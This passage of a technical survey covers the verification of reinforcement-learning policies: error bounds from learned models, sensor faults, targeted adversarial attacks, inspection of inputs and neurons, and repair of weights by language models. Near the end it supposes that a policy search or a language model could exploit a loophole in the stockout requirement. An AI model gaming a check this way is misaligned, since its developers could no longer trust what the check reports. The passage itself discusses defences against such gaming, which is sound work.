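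The inequality also bounds only the average error over the states that the policy visits. The bound for a single state is the average bound divided by the share of steps spent in that state. State 0 accounts for 37% of the steps, so for γ = 0.9 its bound is 0.315 instead of 0.117. If episodes last 200 steps, the starting state accounts for about one step in 200, so its bound is about 200 times the average bound. In a continuous environment, most states have a share of zero, and this calculation gives no bound for them.

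### Estimating the losses from runs

Nobody can calculate L_P directly if the environment is unknown. Estimating the total variation distance in one state would require many samples of what happens next from exactly that state, and most environments cannot return to it on demand. Delgrange and his co-authors therefore use a quantity that needs only one next state per step:

1 − (the learned model's probability of the code that actually came next).

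On average, the sampled estimate of the transition loss L_P is never lower than L_P itself, so it is safe to use in the bound. The experiments allowed an error of 0.01 at 99.5% confidence, for which Hoeffding's inequality requires about 33,400 steps. The proof treats the steps as independent samples, but neighbouring steps of a run resemble each other, so the real confidence is probably lower unless the sampled steps lie far apart.

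More seriously, this substitute counts the environment's randomness as error. Suppose the program learns the four-state example perfectly. State 0 leads to state 1 in 70% of cases. The model gives this transition probability 0.7, so the loss is 0.3. In the other 30% of cases the loss is 0.7, which makes the average loss 0.42. In state 1 the average loss is 0.32. Over a long run, the estimated loss is 0.24, although the true loss is 0. The bound for γ = 0.9 would then be 2.1, so the guarantee would be useless even for a perfect model.

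Delgrange and colleagues point out this remaining loss, which can also appear when the environment is fully predictable. For example, a slow cart may stay in the same code for several steps and then leave it. The code doesn't show when the cart will leave, so the learned model has to represent the departure as random.

### From the variational to the Wasserstein version

The 2021 method trains a variational autoencoder, which adjusts the model to make the recorded runs as likely as possible but does not directly minimise the losses in the bound. The encoder also tends to collapse during training, giving every state the same code. To prevent this, the method has to reward the encoder for using many codes, gradually phase out that reward, and replay rarely seen transitions more often.

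*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaces the training objective with one based on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. For finite models in which distinct outcomes are all at distance 1 from each other, this equals the total variation distance. The new objective contains the reward and transition losses and a term that pulls the long-run behaviour of the distilled policy towards that of the original. In the paper's experiments, the collapse did not occur and distillation was up to ten times faster.

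The 2023 version also predicts the bits of the next code one after another, each depending on those before it. The earlier model predicted each bit independently, which can produce impossible states. Suppose the next state is either the goal or an unsafe state, with probability ½ each, and one bit marks the goal and another marks unsafe states. Predicting the bits independently gives probability ¼ to a state that is both the goal and unsafe, and ¼ to one that is neither.

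### What the experiments guarantee

Both papers use five standard control tasks with two to eight state variables. The 2021 models had between 512 and about 65,000 states, and their estimated transition losses were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. The table gives the 2023 results for γ = 0.99. The bound column applies the inequality above to the estimated loss. The return gap is the difference between the distilled policy's discounted reward in the real environment, averaged over runs, and its discounted reward in the learned model.

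| Task | State variables | Learned states | Transition loss | Bound on failure error | Return gap | Failure value in model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 3.7 | 0.032 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 37.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot (two-link arm) | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 2.2 | 0.002 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 0.04 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 4.3 | 0.035 |

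In all five tasks, the bound is far above 1, so it gives no information about the failure probability. The 2021 report describes the losses as upper bounds on the difference in value, but its inequality multiplies them by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 here. For the bound to fall to 0.01, the estimated loss would have to be about 0.0001.

The return gaps are better evidence that the models are useful. With rewards scaled as the theory requires, returns can range from −50 to 50, so the largest gap is about 4% of the range. This agreement was observed but is not guaranteed, and it concerns the average reward, not the risk of failure. The method also handled up to eight state variables, more than the cell-based methods manage for neural systems, because the encoder can ignore distinctions that don't matter for the task.

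Depending on the task, a failure is an unsafe position or a goal not reached by the end of the episode. The failure values are discounted, so a failure after 200 steps counts as only 0.13. The pendulum policy fails if it ends an episode outside the safe region, and a standard pendulum episode lasts 200 steps. If the learned episodes were equally long, a value of 0.035 would mean that about a quarter of them end in failure.

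In the 2023 experiments, the distilled policies' average reward approached that of the original policies and sometimes exceeded it. Delgrange and colleagues suggest that distillation can remove erratic behaviour, because the distilled policy has to act the same way in all states that share a code. They found that policies very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, were laborious to distil. They measured performance over only 30 episodes at a time, and even 30 episodes without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

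### Where the guarantee is weakest

As with controllers extracted from recurrent networks, the guarantee holds only if the developer deploys the policy that was checked, which here is the distilled policy with its encoder. The bound uses the losses on states that the distilled policy visits, but training measures them on states that the original policy visits, so estimating them for the bound requires running the distilled policy. The estimate no longer applies if the environment changes or episodes start from different states.

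Rare failures are the hardest case because they barely affect an average. Suppose the policy enters a dangerous state once in 10,000 steps and always fails there, but the learned model treats the state as safe. This mistake adds only 0.0001 to the transition loss, a hundredth of the sampling error allowed in the experiments. A sample of 33,400 steps would contain about three such visits. The policy would fail in about 2% of 200-step runs, but the model might show no risk.

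More data would tighten the bound, but for estimating a single failure probability, direct simulation is clearly a better use of the data. Estimating the loss precisely enough to add only 0.01 to the bound at γ = 0.99 takes about 330 million steps. The same steps give 1.6 million runs of 200 steps, from which statistical model checking could estimate the distilled policy's failure probability to within about 0.001, with no learned model and no discounting. The learned model is more useful for exploring the policy's behavior. A developer can use it to answer many questions without new runs and to find which states account for the risk, then confirm the important answers by simulation.

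### Later work

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) acknowledges that current estimates of a learned model's error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment. He describes a warehouse robot that trained mostly in a main corridor and then finds a shortcut that seems to offer a high reward. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because it has no data on the forklifts there.

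Delgrange proposes to keep updating the error estimates while the agent learns, so that a verifier can mark a route as uncertified, reject a risky policy change or send the agent to collect more data. The proposal is a research agenda and has not been tested. One starting point is safe policy improvement, which keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the current one in all of them. This method needs a lot of data and has worked mainly in small finite environments. According to Delgrange, recent work extends the theory to deep reinforcement learning but does not provide a practical algorithm that uses the learned model to choose actions.

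*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) is about building a policy for a large task from policies for smaller ones. If a robot has to cross ten rooms, and the policy for each room succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every place where the robot might enter, the whole trip succeeds with probability at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A bound on the average error is not enough here, because the policy for one room may take the robot to a doorway that rarely came up in training for the next room.

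## How a policy holds up under sensor error and attack

Most of the calculations so far give the policy a correct reading of the state. In use, a gauge may be coarse, a camera may misjudge a distance, or an attacker may alter a reading on its way to the network. The chain construction can handle all of these if the model separates the true state, which determines what happens next, from the reading the policy receives. If O(o|s) is the probability of reading o in state s, and π(o) is the action the policy takes on that reading, the chain moves from s to t with probability

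P(s,t) = Σ O(o|s) · P(s,π(o),t),

where the sum covers all possible readings. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* lists the observation function as a separate input to the tool for this reason. Storm then solves the chain as usual, and the change in failure probability shows how much the error matters.

Suppose the policy in the four-state example is a network that receives the state's number and chooses a0 for state 0 and a1 for state 1. State 1 offers only a0, so COOL-MC uses a0 there instead, and the failure probability is 0.14 as before. If a sensor reports 0 in state 1, the network's choice changes, but the failure probability stays at 0.14. If a sensor reports 1 in state 0, one choice also changes, and the failure probability rises to 0.68. A test that only counts changed actions would rate the two faults equally serious.

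If the sensor in state 0 is wrong at random in 10% of runs, the failure probability is 0.9 · 0.14 + 0.1 · 0.68 = 0.194. This is an average over random errors, while 0.68 is the worst case.

### A taxi with a coarse fuel gauge

The 2022 version of COOL-MC can alter a policy's input in two ways. One is feature remapping, which replaces the value of one input feature with another value before it reaches the network. If a state consists of the feature i and the remaining features q, the altered policy takes the action π(q,μ(i)), where μ(i) is the value the network receives in place of i. The policy still takes one action in each state, so the result is a Markov chain, and model checking gives a single probability.

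Gross and his co-authors used remapping on two taxi policies that they had trained with a ten-unit fuel tank. They first changed the environment, giving the taxi tanks of four to ten units. Then they kept the ten-unit tank but capped the gauge. With a cap of 6, the network receives the value 6 whenever the tank holds 6 to 10 units. Finally, they combined a capped gauge with different tanks, because a manufacturer might want to install one policy in cars of several sizes. For each case they calculated the probabilities of running out of fuel and of finishing two jobs. With the original tank and an exact gauge, the better policy never runs out and always finishes both jobs.

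Unlike remapping, feature abstraction doesn't require the developer to know what the faulty sensor will report, only which values it may confuse. The developer groups these values, and in each state the altered policy may take any action that the original would take for any value in the same group. If the network would drive on with 10 units of fuel but turn back with 8, and the gauge can't distinguish 8, 9 and 10, the altered policy allows both actions at all three levels. A policy that allows several actions in a state is called permissive.

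A permissive policy can allow more than one action in a state, so it induces an MDP, as a team with an unknown agent does. Storm computes the lowest and highest failure probabilities for this MDP. In the four-state example, a sensor that confuses states 0 and 1 makes both actions possible in state 0, so the failure probability is 0.14 in the best case and 0.68 in the worst.

The results for the original policy and for any remapping that stays within the groups always lie between the two. The worst case can be too pessimistic for a real gauge because it allows the policy to act as if the tank held 8 units at one moment and 10 at the next. A gauge that always reports the same value for a group would not produce that sequence.

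In the taxi experiment, a group starting at 8 contains the levels 8, 9 and 10, and a group starting at 9 contains 9 and 10. Gross and his co-authors found that the best and worst cases moved closer together as the groups became smaller. If these cases are still far apart with the groups that a cheap gauge would produce, the developer has a reason to buy a better gauge or retrain the policy. If they are close, the extra precision is unnecessary.

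### Attacks aimed at a stated property

Sensor faults are accidental, but an attacker can choose the errors. Small changes to a network's input can change its action, and most early attacks on reinforcement-learning policies aimed to lower the reward. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022), by Gross and colleagues, instead considers an attacker who wants to change a particular property, such as the probability of a collision.

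The method works as follows:

1. Fix a limit on how much the attacker may change the observation.
2. Take a candidate attack, a rule that alters the observation within this limit, and build the induced Markov chain of the policy with the altered input.
3. Calculate the property's probability in this chain. The difference from the probability without an attack is the attack's property impact.
4. Choose the attack with the largest impact.

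In the four-state example, the attack that reports 1 in state 0 has an impact of 0.68 − 0.14 = 0.54, and the attack that reports 0 in state 1 has an impact of 0.

An attack that lowers a policy's reward can fail to make the policy more likely to violate the property being checked. For example, an attacker who makes the blood bank's platelet stock look lower than it is could cause the policy to order too much. The extra waste would lower the reward, but the probability of a stockout would probably fall.

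Gross and colleagues tested property impact as a way of choosing attacks on a stated property. On Freeway, the road-crossing game, they compared their attack with one designed to lower the reward, and the results supported the approach. They also compared it with the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that calculates which direction to move each input to disturb the network's output most, then moves every input slightly in its calculated direction. Because this method considers one decision at a time, it may alter inputs at decisions that hardly affect safety.

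A permissive policy gives a worst case. In each state, it may take any action the network would choose for some observation within the attacker's reach. The highest failure probability in the resulting MDP is an upper bound for any attack of that size, including attacks that change the observation differently in each state. The bound is exact for an attacker who knows the true state and can choose any of these observations at each step. For a weaker attacker it may be too high, and the gap between the bound and the failure probability under the best known attack shows how much of the risk remains unexplained.

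Finding the best attack by trying every candidate takes a lot of computation because each one needs its own chain. If an attacker could change each of the blood-bank network's eight inputs by −1, 0 or +1 unit, and had to make the same change at every step, there would be 3⁸ − 1 = 6,560 attacks to check. The permissive policy needs only one model, but that model can be much larger than a single chain.

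Gross and colleagues defended the policy with adversarial training, which continues to train it on attacked observations. This repaired the weakness in one feature but made the policy more vulnerable in the others. A developer who tested only the repaired feature would have concluded that the defence had worked. Repeating the calculation for every feature after each round of training avoids this mistake, as long as the model is small enough.

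Later research on attacks also separates safety from reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who changes the observations of some agents in a team by a limited amount. It measures an attack's effectiveness by the rise in safety cost, and its stealth by how well the reward is preserved. An operator who monitors only the average reward would not notice a stealthy attack. These results show the damage from one attack, which may be less than the worst case.

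### Replacing a camera with its error rates

A camera, unlike a fuel gauge with its handful of readings, can produce too many different images to assign a probability to each one. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the camera and the vision network with a table of how often the network mistakes one state for another.

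The system studied is an experimental one from Boeing that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from an image of 360 × 200 pixels, and a simple controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. Only the vision part is a neural network, but the same table could be used with a trained policy in place of the controller.

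The model divides the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three. The team ran TaxiNet on 11,108 test images and counted its answers in a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true value and one column for each estimate. These are the results for the heading:

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
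| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The percentages become the observation probabilities O(o|s) in the Markov chain. When an aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, the controller should continue straight. The two confusion matrices imply that it does so with probability 0.614, steers right with probability 0.266 and steers left with probability 0.121. An unnecessary turn is usually harmless, because the controller can correct it at the next step. The analysis needs to find how often several errors combine into a failure, which means leaving the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the line) or turning more than 35 degrees away from the line.

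The team also added a run-time guard. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to search the network's internal values for patterns that go with large errors. The system discards any image that produces such a pattern and takes another, and it stops after ten rejected images in a row. The last two rows of the next table come from solving the paper's Markov chains for three moves from the centre line.

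| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 100% | 82.1% |
| Position estimated correctly | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading estimated correctly | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Exceeds the heading limit | 0.017 | 0.008 |

The guard improves accuracy by only a few percentage points but halves the probability of failure, because a failure within three moves requires more than one bad decision. Accuracy figures alone would not show this. Three moves is a short horizon, but PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon setting of 30.

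All four failure probabilities are averages over the test images. Using them assumes that the mix of images stays the same in use and that the test images are independent samples from it. The chain also draws each step's error independently of the previous one, but real errors often persist, for example when the sun dazzles a camera for several images in a row.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors in successive images are independent. Under that assumption, the chain exceeds the heading limit within two moves with probability 0.01. If the second image always produced the same estimates as the first, the controller would repeat its first action, every unnecessary turn would become a double turn, and the probability would rise to 0.386. Complete repetition is an extreme assumption, but the true probability could lie between these two figures or even outside them. The guard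 also depends on independence. If each image independently fails the check with probability 0.179, ten failures in a row have a probability of about one in 30 million, but a dirty lens could make every image fail.

The percentages are also estimates from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to turn the counts into confidence intervals for the failure probability, but FACT did not get beyond three moves within two hours. Even to reach three moves, they left out errors that never occurred in the test set. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.14%. On a smaller version of the problem, including such errors made little difference.

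### Perception models since 2024

Several later methods relax these assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate confusion matrix for each environment condition, such as a type of weather or lighting, and bounds the failure probability when conditions change during a run. This captures errors that persist in poor light. Within one condition, the estimate still depends only on the current state, so the method would treat an error caused by a particular mark on the ground as an independent random error at every step.

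*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) replaces each error rate with an interval, which makes the model an interval MDP. The intervals account for limited data, and a fitted curve accounts for differences within a cell, since a detector that misses a car at 50 metres may find it at 45. The method was tested in the driving simulator CARLA on a car's automatic emergency brake that uses the object detector YOLO11. It computes the worst case over error rates within the intervals, but each rate still describes how often the detector errs on average.

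Intervals on the perception error rates don't help if the system moves to an environment with different rates. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* therefore adds a second step that uses data from the new environment to check whether the assumptions about perception still hold.

### How much error a policy can tolerate

All of these calculations start from a given error and return a failure probability. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) instead looks for the largest change in the observation probabilities for which a policy's value stays above a chosen threshold. This suits a developer who knows that a camera will drift out of calibration but not by how much.

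In the four-state example, a sensor that is wrong in state 0 with probability e gives a failure probability of 0.14 + 0.54e. If the limit is 0.2, the policy tolerates an error rate of up to 0.11, and if the limit is 0.14, it tolerates none. This tolerance is a worst-case figure, because the policy has to meet the limit under every change of that size. In the sticky variant, the change depends only on the state and the action and stays the same throughout the run, like the error from a badly mounted camera.

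For systems too large for a finite model, simulation can estimate the effect of random noise. *CORE-RL* (2026) tested a PPO policy on SafetyPointGoal, a task in which a simulated robot must reach a goal without exceeding a budget for unsafe behaviour. Each row covers 10,000 episodes, and the noise is uniform. The upper limits are Clopper-Pearson, corrected for testing nine noise settings.

| Noise in actions | Noise in observations | Share of episodes that fail | Upper limit |
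|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 31.8% | 32.9% |

The policy's failure rate exceeds the required limit of 5% even without noise. Noise of 0.05 in the actions has little effect, but the same amount in the observations more than doubles the failure rate. At observation noise of 0.10, 26.0% of episodes exceed the safety budget and 8.5% miss the goal, and some do both. Checking only whether the robot reached its goal would have missed most of these failures.

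These failure rates are averages over random noise, and the upper limits account only for the finite number of episodes. An attacker who could choose the noise within the same range might cause failures far more often than 32.9% of the time.

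## Which inputs and actions the safety probability depends on

A developer can also modify a policy, rebuild the induced Markov chain and measure how much the failure probability changes. This shows which inputs and actions the policy's safety depends on and can guide repairs. Gross applied four such methods to the blood-bank policy, which runs out of stock within 200 steps with probability 0.029 and fills its store with probability 0.0105.

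### Removing an input

Feature pruning sets to zero all the weights from one input to the network's first layer. COOL-MC builds a new chain with the pruned network, and Storm recomputes the probability.

*Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) tests the effect of pruning policy inputs in five small environments. In the collision-avoidance task, the policy avoided obstacles for 100 steps with probability 0.68, and pruning the input x lowered this to 0.25. Pruning one input of the Freeway policy lowered its probability of crossing safely from 0.99 to 0.98. In the other three tasks, pruning an input made no difference. For example, the taxi still completed two jobs with probability 1 without the passenger's x-coordinate as an input.

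They also deleted individual weights. Deleting the smallest weights first removed more connections before the taxi policy got worse than deleting them at random.

For the blood bank, Gross pruned one input at a time. The table converts his percentage changes into probabilities.

| Pruned input | Stockout probability | Full-store probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.029 | 0.0105 |
| Stock with 5 days left | 0.33 | 0.0102 |
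| Stock with 4 days left | 0.29 | 0.0128 |
| Stock with 2 days left | slightly lower | 0.0118 |
| Stock on its last day | slightly lower | 0.0144 |
| Weekday | slightly lower | almost unchanged |
| Order on its way | unchanged | unchanged |

The two freshest classes of stock matter most for avoiding stockouts, and the oldest matters most for avoiding a full store. Gross describes the small improvements, up to 30% for stockouts, as a sign that some inputs add noise to the policy's decisions.

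### What a zeroed input shows

Pruning all of an input's weights has the same effect as fixing that input at 0, so it is a special case of feature remapping, the method used on the taxi's fuel gauge. The effect of pruning therefore depends on what 0 means for that input. For the weekday, 0 stands for Monday, so the pruned policy orders as if every day were Monday.

Stock with five days left is whatever the blood bank ordered the day before. It is always 0 on Sundays and Mondays because the policy cannot order at weekends, but on a Wednesday it is 0 only if the policy ordered nothing on Tuesday. The pruned network therefore receives combinations of weekday and stock that may hardly ever have occurred in training. Some of the rise in risk may come from these unusual inputs rather than from the missing information.

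The direction of the change is also odd, because a network whose input shows no fresh stock should order more, which ought to prevent stockouts. Instead, stockouts became more than eleven times as likely. COOL-MC's rule for unavailable actions could be part of the reason. The rule cancels orders that are too large for the store, and a network whose input understates the stock may place such orders.

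In the four-state example, the effect of pruning depends on an arbitrary choice, which is how the modeller numbers the states. Suppose the network receives the state's number and chooses a0 for 0 and a1 for 1. Pruning makes its input 0 in every state, so it still chooses a0 at the start, and the failure probability stays at 0.14. Now suppose the modeller had numbered the starting state 1 and the middle state 0, and the network chose the same action in each state as before. Pruning again makes its input 0, but it now chooses a1 at the start, and the failure probability rises to 0.68. The two policies behave identically before pruning, but only the second appears to depend on its input.

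A fairer test would replace the input with a value drawn at random from those that occur in the chain. The construction for random sensor errors can handle this without changes. The network would then never receive an impossible value, though it could still receive an impossible combination of input values. Retraining a network without the input instead tests whether the task requires that information.

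Pruning one input at a time can also miss a dependence. If two inputs carry the same information, the safety probability may change only when both are pruned.

An unchanged probability also needs careful interpretation. Gross suggests that pruning the input for the order in transit leaves the probability unchanged because the policy has learned to infer what it needs from the stock. A simpler explanation is that each order arrives before the next ordering decision, so this input gives the policy no new information when it orders.

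### Ranking inputs state by state

Permutation ranking keeps the network's weights fixed and shuffles the values of one input across the states of the chain. It leaves the other inputs unchanged and records how often the network's action changes. COOL-MC then labels each state with the input whose shuffling changes the action most often. The label imp_x1, for example, marks the states where the oldest stock matters most.

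PCTL queries can use these labels like any others. P=? [F≤10 imp_x1] computes the probability of reaching a state labelled imp_x1 within 10 steps. Another query computes the probability of ever reaching a Friday on which the weekday is not the most important input, which could reveal a policy that fails to prepare for the weekend.

Gross calculated the expected number of steps until each input first becomes the most important one. The oldest stock is the most important in the initial state. The weekday takes 3 steps, the order on its way 9.5, the freshest stock 10.7, and the stock with three days left 20.9, which is about ten days. These numbers don't measure how often an input matters afterwards.

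The input for the order on its way ranks first under permutation in some states, even though pruning it changed neither risk. This is possible because permutation counts changed actions, and many changed actions are harmless. In the demand step the model has only one action, so the network's choice has no effect.

In the bridge-maintenance study, Gross ranked the inputs by gradient, which measures how steeply the network's output changes when an input changes slightly. The condition of bridge 1 ranked above the conditions of the other two bridges, but when he rounded it from ten levels to three, the failure probability only fell from 0.03547 to 0.03542. The policy therefore needs at most a coarse value for that bridge's condition to keep nearly the same failure probability, however sensitive its output is to the exact value.

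*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* ranks the inputs of a policy that receives 47 measurements of a patient and achieves the best possible survival probability in the model, 0.8751. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours is the most important input in 93.4% of the states, and pruning it lowers the survival probability more than pruning any other input. Gross concludes that the policy may mostly continue or adjust earlier doses instead of responding to the patient's condition. If so, it could fail in a hospital where earlier doses don't reliably indicate how ill a patient is.

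The concern is reasonable, but the model makes such a shortcut easy. It has only 716 patient states, each with fixed measurements, so a network can recognise a state from any input whose value differs between states. Neither an average survival figure nor a model check alone would reveal the shortcut, because it works perfectly inside the model.

### Which actions the policy uses

Action labelling marks each state with the action the policy takes there. The model checker can then compute the expected number of steps until the policy first orders, say, 14 units.

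For seven of the 31 order sizes, the expected time until the policy first chooses them is infinite, and Gross concludes that it never does (his discussion section gives the number as six). The policy chooses most of the others quickly. An order of 19 units takes about 400 million steps on average, or more than half a million years, so it doesn't matter in practice, although the model allows it.

A reachability probability of 0 proves that a policy never takes an action, but an infinite expected time does not. Under a0 in the four-state example, the expected time to reach the goal is infinite because 14% of runs never reach it, even though the other 86% do.

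Labels also make it possible to measure separately how many states an action covers and how many runs involve it. The sepsis policy gives the maximum dose of both fluids and blood-pressure drugs in 2.8% of states, but 10.3% of patients receive that combination at some point. An "until" query shows that 21.6% of patients survive without receiving either treatment.

Action replacement swaps one action for another in every state where the policy chooses the first, then rebuilds the chain. The blood-bank policy orders 14 units in 11.8% of its reachable states. When Gross replaced these orders with orders of 6, the stockout probability went from 0.029 to 0.0287 and the full-store probability from 0.0105 to 0.0103.

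Gross infers that the policy places these orders when stock is plentiful. The policy can also order again the next day if stock is low, so a smaller order may only delay part of the supply. Although the net change is small, the risk may rise in some states and fall in others by larger amounts that cancel out. Storm's value for each state would show whether that happens.

### Inside the network

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, looked at the neurons between the inputs and the actions. Model checking supplies the states to study:

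1. COOL-MC builds the chain for a safety property and collects its states.
2. The program feeds these states to the network and records how strongly each neuron responds.
3. It calculates the correlation between every pair of neurons and draws a graph in which correlated neurons have strong links.
4. PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, gives a high score to neurons with strong links to other high-scoring neurons. A second algorithm groups neurons that have stronger links to each other than to the rest.

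For a taxi policy, 12 states were relevant to finishing one job and 206 to finishing two. The highest-ranked neuron was in the first hidden layer for one job and in the third for two. The groups of neurons overlapped by about 97%, so largely the same parts of the network are used for both.

They also split the 206 states by how much the choice of action matters, counting a state as critical if the network's scores for its best and worst actions differed by at least 100. Twenty-two states were critical. Whether the passenger was on board ranked among the top inputs only in those states. The groups overlapped by about 93%.

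As a check, they pruned the highest-ranked inputs. Without the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs, the probability of finishing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, which suggests the taxi was guessing among four possible destinations. Without the fuel level, the destination's x-coordinate and the number of completed jobs, the probability of finishing one job fell to 0.

The check supports the ranking only weakly. A run ends when the tank is empty, so the network never had to act at a fuel level of 0. Pruning the lowest-ranked inputs as well would show whether the ranking separates important inputs from unimportant ones.

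Twelve states are also very few for calculating correlations, since about one in 20 pairs of unrelated neurons would show a correlation stronger than 0.58 by chance. The destination and the number of completed jobs don't change during the first job, so any correlation they have with other neurons must come from the states where the job has just ended.

### Repairing a policy with the checked probability

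The same loop of changing and re-checking can improve a policy. In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) repaired individual decisions of a cleaning robot that ran out of energy with probability 0.603. They collected the states in which the policy's action led directly to a violation and asked GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model, to explain each mistake and propose another action. Using the proposed actions lowered the probability to 0.406, while using the policy's own second choice raised it to 0.660.

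This repair goes back only one state before a violation. A robot that runs out of energy may have made its mistake much earlier, when it passed a charger. If the whole MDP fits into memory, Storm alone can find the best action in every state, so the language model mainly contributes the explanation. Gross and Spieker reviewed 44 explanations and judged about three quarters of them correct.

Editing the network's weights is a more general way to repair it. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes an example that MIT researchers published that November. The language model GPT-6 Astra repaired a failing policy for a simulated car in one reply by changing 3.5% of the policy's weights.

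Later in the month, Gross combined weight editing with model checking. His program has three steps:

1. A language model receives the PRISM model, the requirement and the shape of the network, and writes every weight. It also lists 5 to 20 states with the action it intends in each, and the program returns the answer for correction if the network acts differently.
2. Storm computes the optimal actions in all relevant states of the MDP. The language model sees up to 200 states where the network chooses differently and edits the weights.
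3. COOL-MC and Storm calculate the probability that the policy meets the requirement. If it falls short, the language model receives the probability, the network's actions in up to 200 reachable states and one simulated run, and edits the weights again.

It is possible to write the weights by hand because small networks can express exact rules. If fuel is a whole number, max(0, fuel − 3) − max(0, fuel − 4) equals 1 when the tank holds at least 4 units and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units can compute this, and later layers can combine several such conditions into a decision.

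Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on three small environments with three runs each. All 18 policies reached the best possible probability when first created, so neither repair step was needed.

Six further runs had a harder requirement, that the taxi complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. In one run, the first network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states but met the requirement with probability 1. Step 2 raised that share to 98.4% but lowered the probability to 0. One wrong action is enough to cause this if the taxi always passes through the state where it occurs. One round of feedback in step 3 brought the probability back to 1.

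This is the only case in which model-checking feedback repaired a network, because the other 23 of the 24 policies already met their requirement when they were created. Gross calls for harder tests. The case is better evidence for re-checking after every edit than for the language models' ability to repair networks.

It is also unclear whether the approach would work on policies trained by reinforcement learning. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that networks written by language models behave like translated programs. Two language models turned such a network for Breakout back into code that chose the same action in all 49,189 game states tested. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, whereas a trained network uses nearly all of its weights. In Gross's study, the language model also received its own notes on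 what the neurons compute, and no such notes exist for a trained network. According to *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for these skills, language models still lack the precision to patch networks without causing damage elsewhere.

Gross's program shows the language model what the network does but not which states cause the violation. Adding a counterexample from a model checker might help. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) defines a counterexample as a minimal part of the model that already violates the requirement. Suppose the limit on the probability of failure in the four-state example is 0.5 and the policy picks a1. The direct move from state 0 to failure has probability 0.6, which exceeds the limit on its own, so the repair can ignore the route through state 1.

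### What repeated checking can and cannot hide

Repairing a policy by simulation can overfit, since the edit with the best estimated safety probability may only suit the simulated runs. Exact model checking avoids this because it computes the probability over every run of the chain. The result is just as reliable after many edits, so developers don't need fresh samples or a correction for the number of attempts.

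Repeated edits can still exploit errors in the model or in the requirement. For example, the blood-bank model checks for stockouts only after the morning delivery, so a policy could order one unit a day from Monday to Thursday and a very large batch on Friday, and almost never count as running out. But the batch would expire on Wednesday, leaving at most a few units on Thursday and Friday, when demand averages 5 and 6.5 units respectively.

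Any search guided only by the stockout probability could arrive at such a policy, and a language model given the PRISM code could find the loophole there. A repaired network could also rely on COOL-MC's rule for unavailable actions, which Gross's prompts describe.

A developer can guard against this by keeping some requirements and model variants out of the feedback and checking them only at the end. For the blood bank, checking the expected number of unmet requests would expose the Friday policy at once. Gross's three-job test exposed two of the taxi networks in this way. If the developer uses those failures to repair the policy, the next version needs new variants for its final check.

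## What a computed safety probability certifies

The blood-bank policy runs out of stock within 200 steps with probability 0.029, and the aircraft networks allow a near-collision with probability below 0.0605. The first number is exact, but the second is an upper bound that may be well above the true probability, so comparing them does little to show which system is more dangerous. Both numbers also describe a model, and whether they hold for a real blood bank or a real pilot depends on premises that the calculation does not test.

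### What each result asserts

| Method | What the result asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model checking | The probability has this value, up to numerical error | 0.029 for a stockout |
| Cells and interval MDPs | The probability is at most (or at least) this value from every state in the cell | At most 0.0605 for a near-collision |
| Simulation | The probability lies in this range, from a procedure that gives a wrong range at most 5% of the time | 0.02 to 0.04, from 29 failures in 1,000 runs |
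| Supermartingale certificate | The policy reaches its goal safely with at least this probability, without a time limit | At least 0.999999 for a pendulum |
| Learned model | The discounted failure probability differs from the model's by at most this much, on average over visited states | At most 39.6 for a pole on a cart, which is no limit at all |

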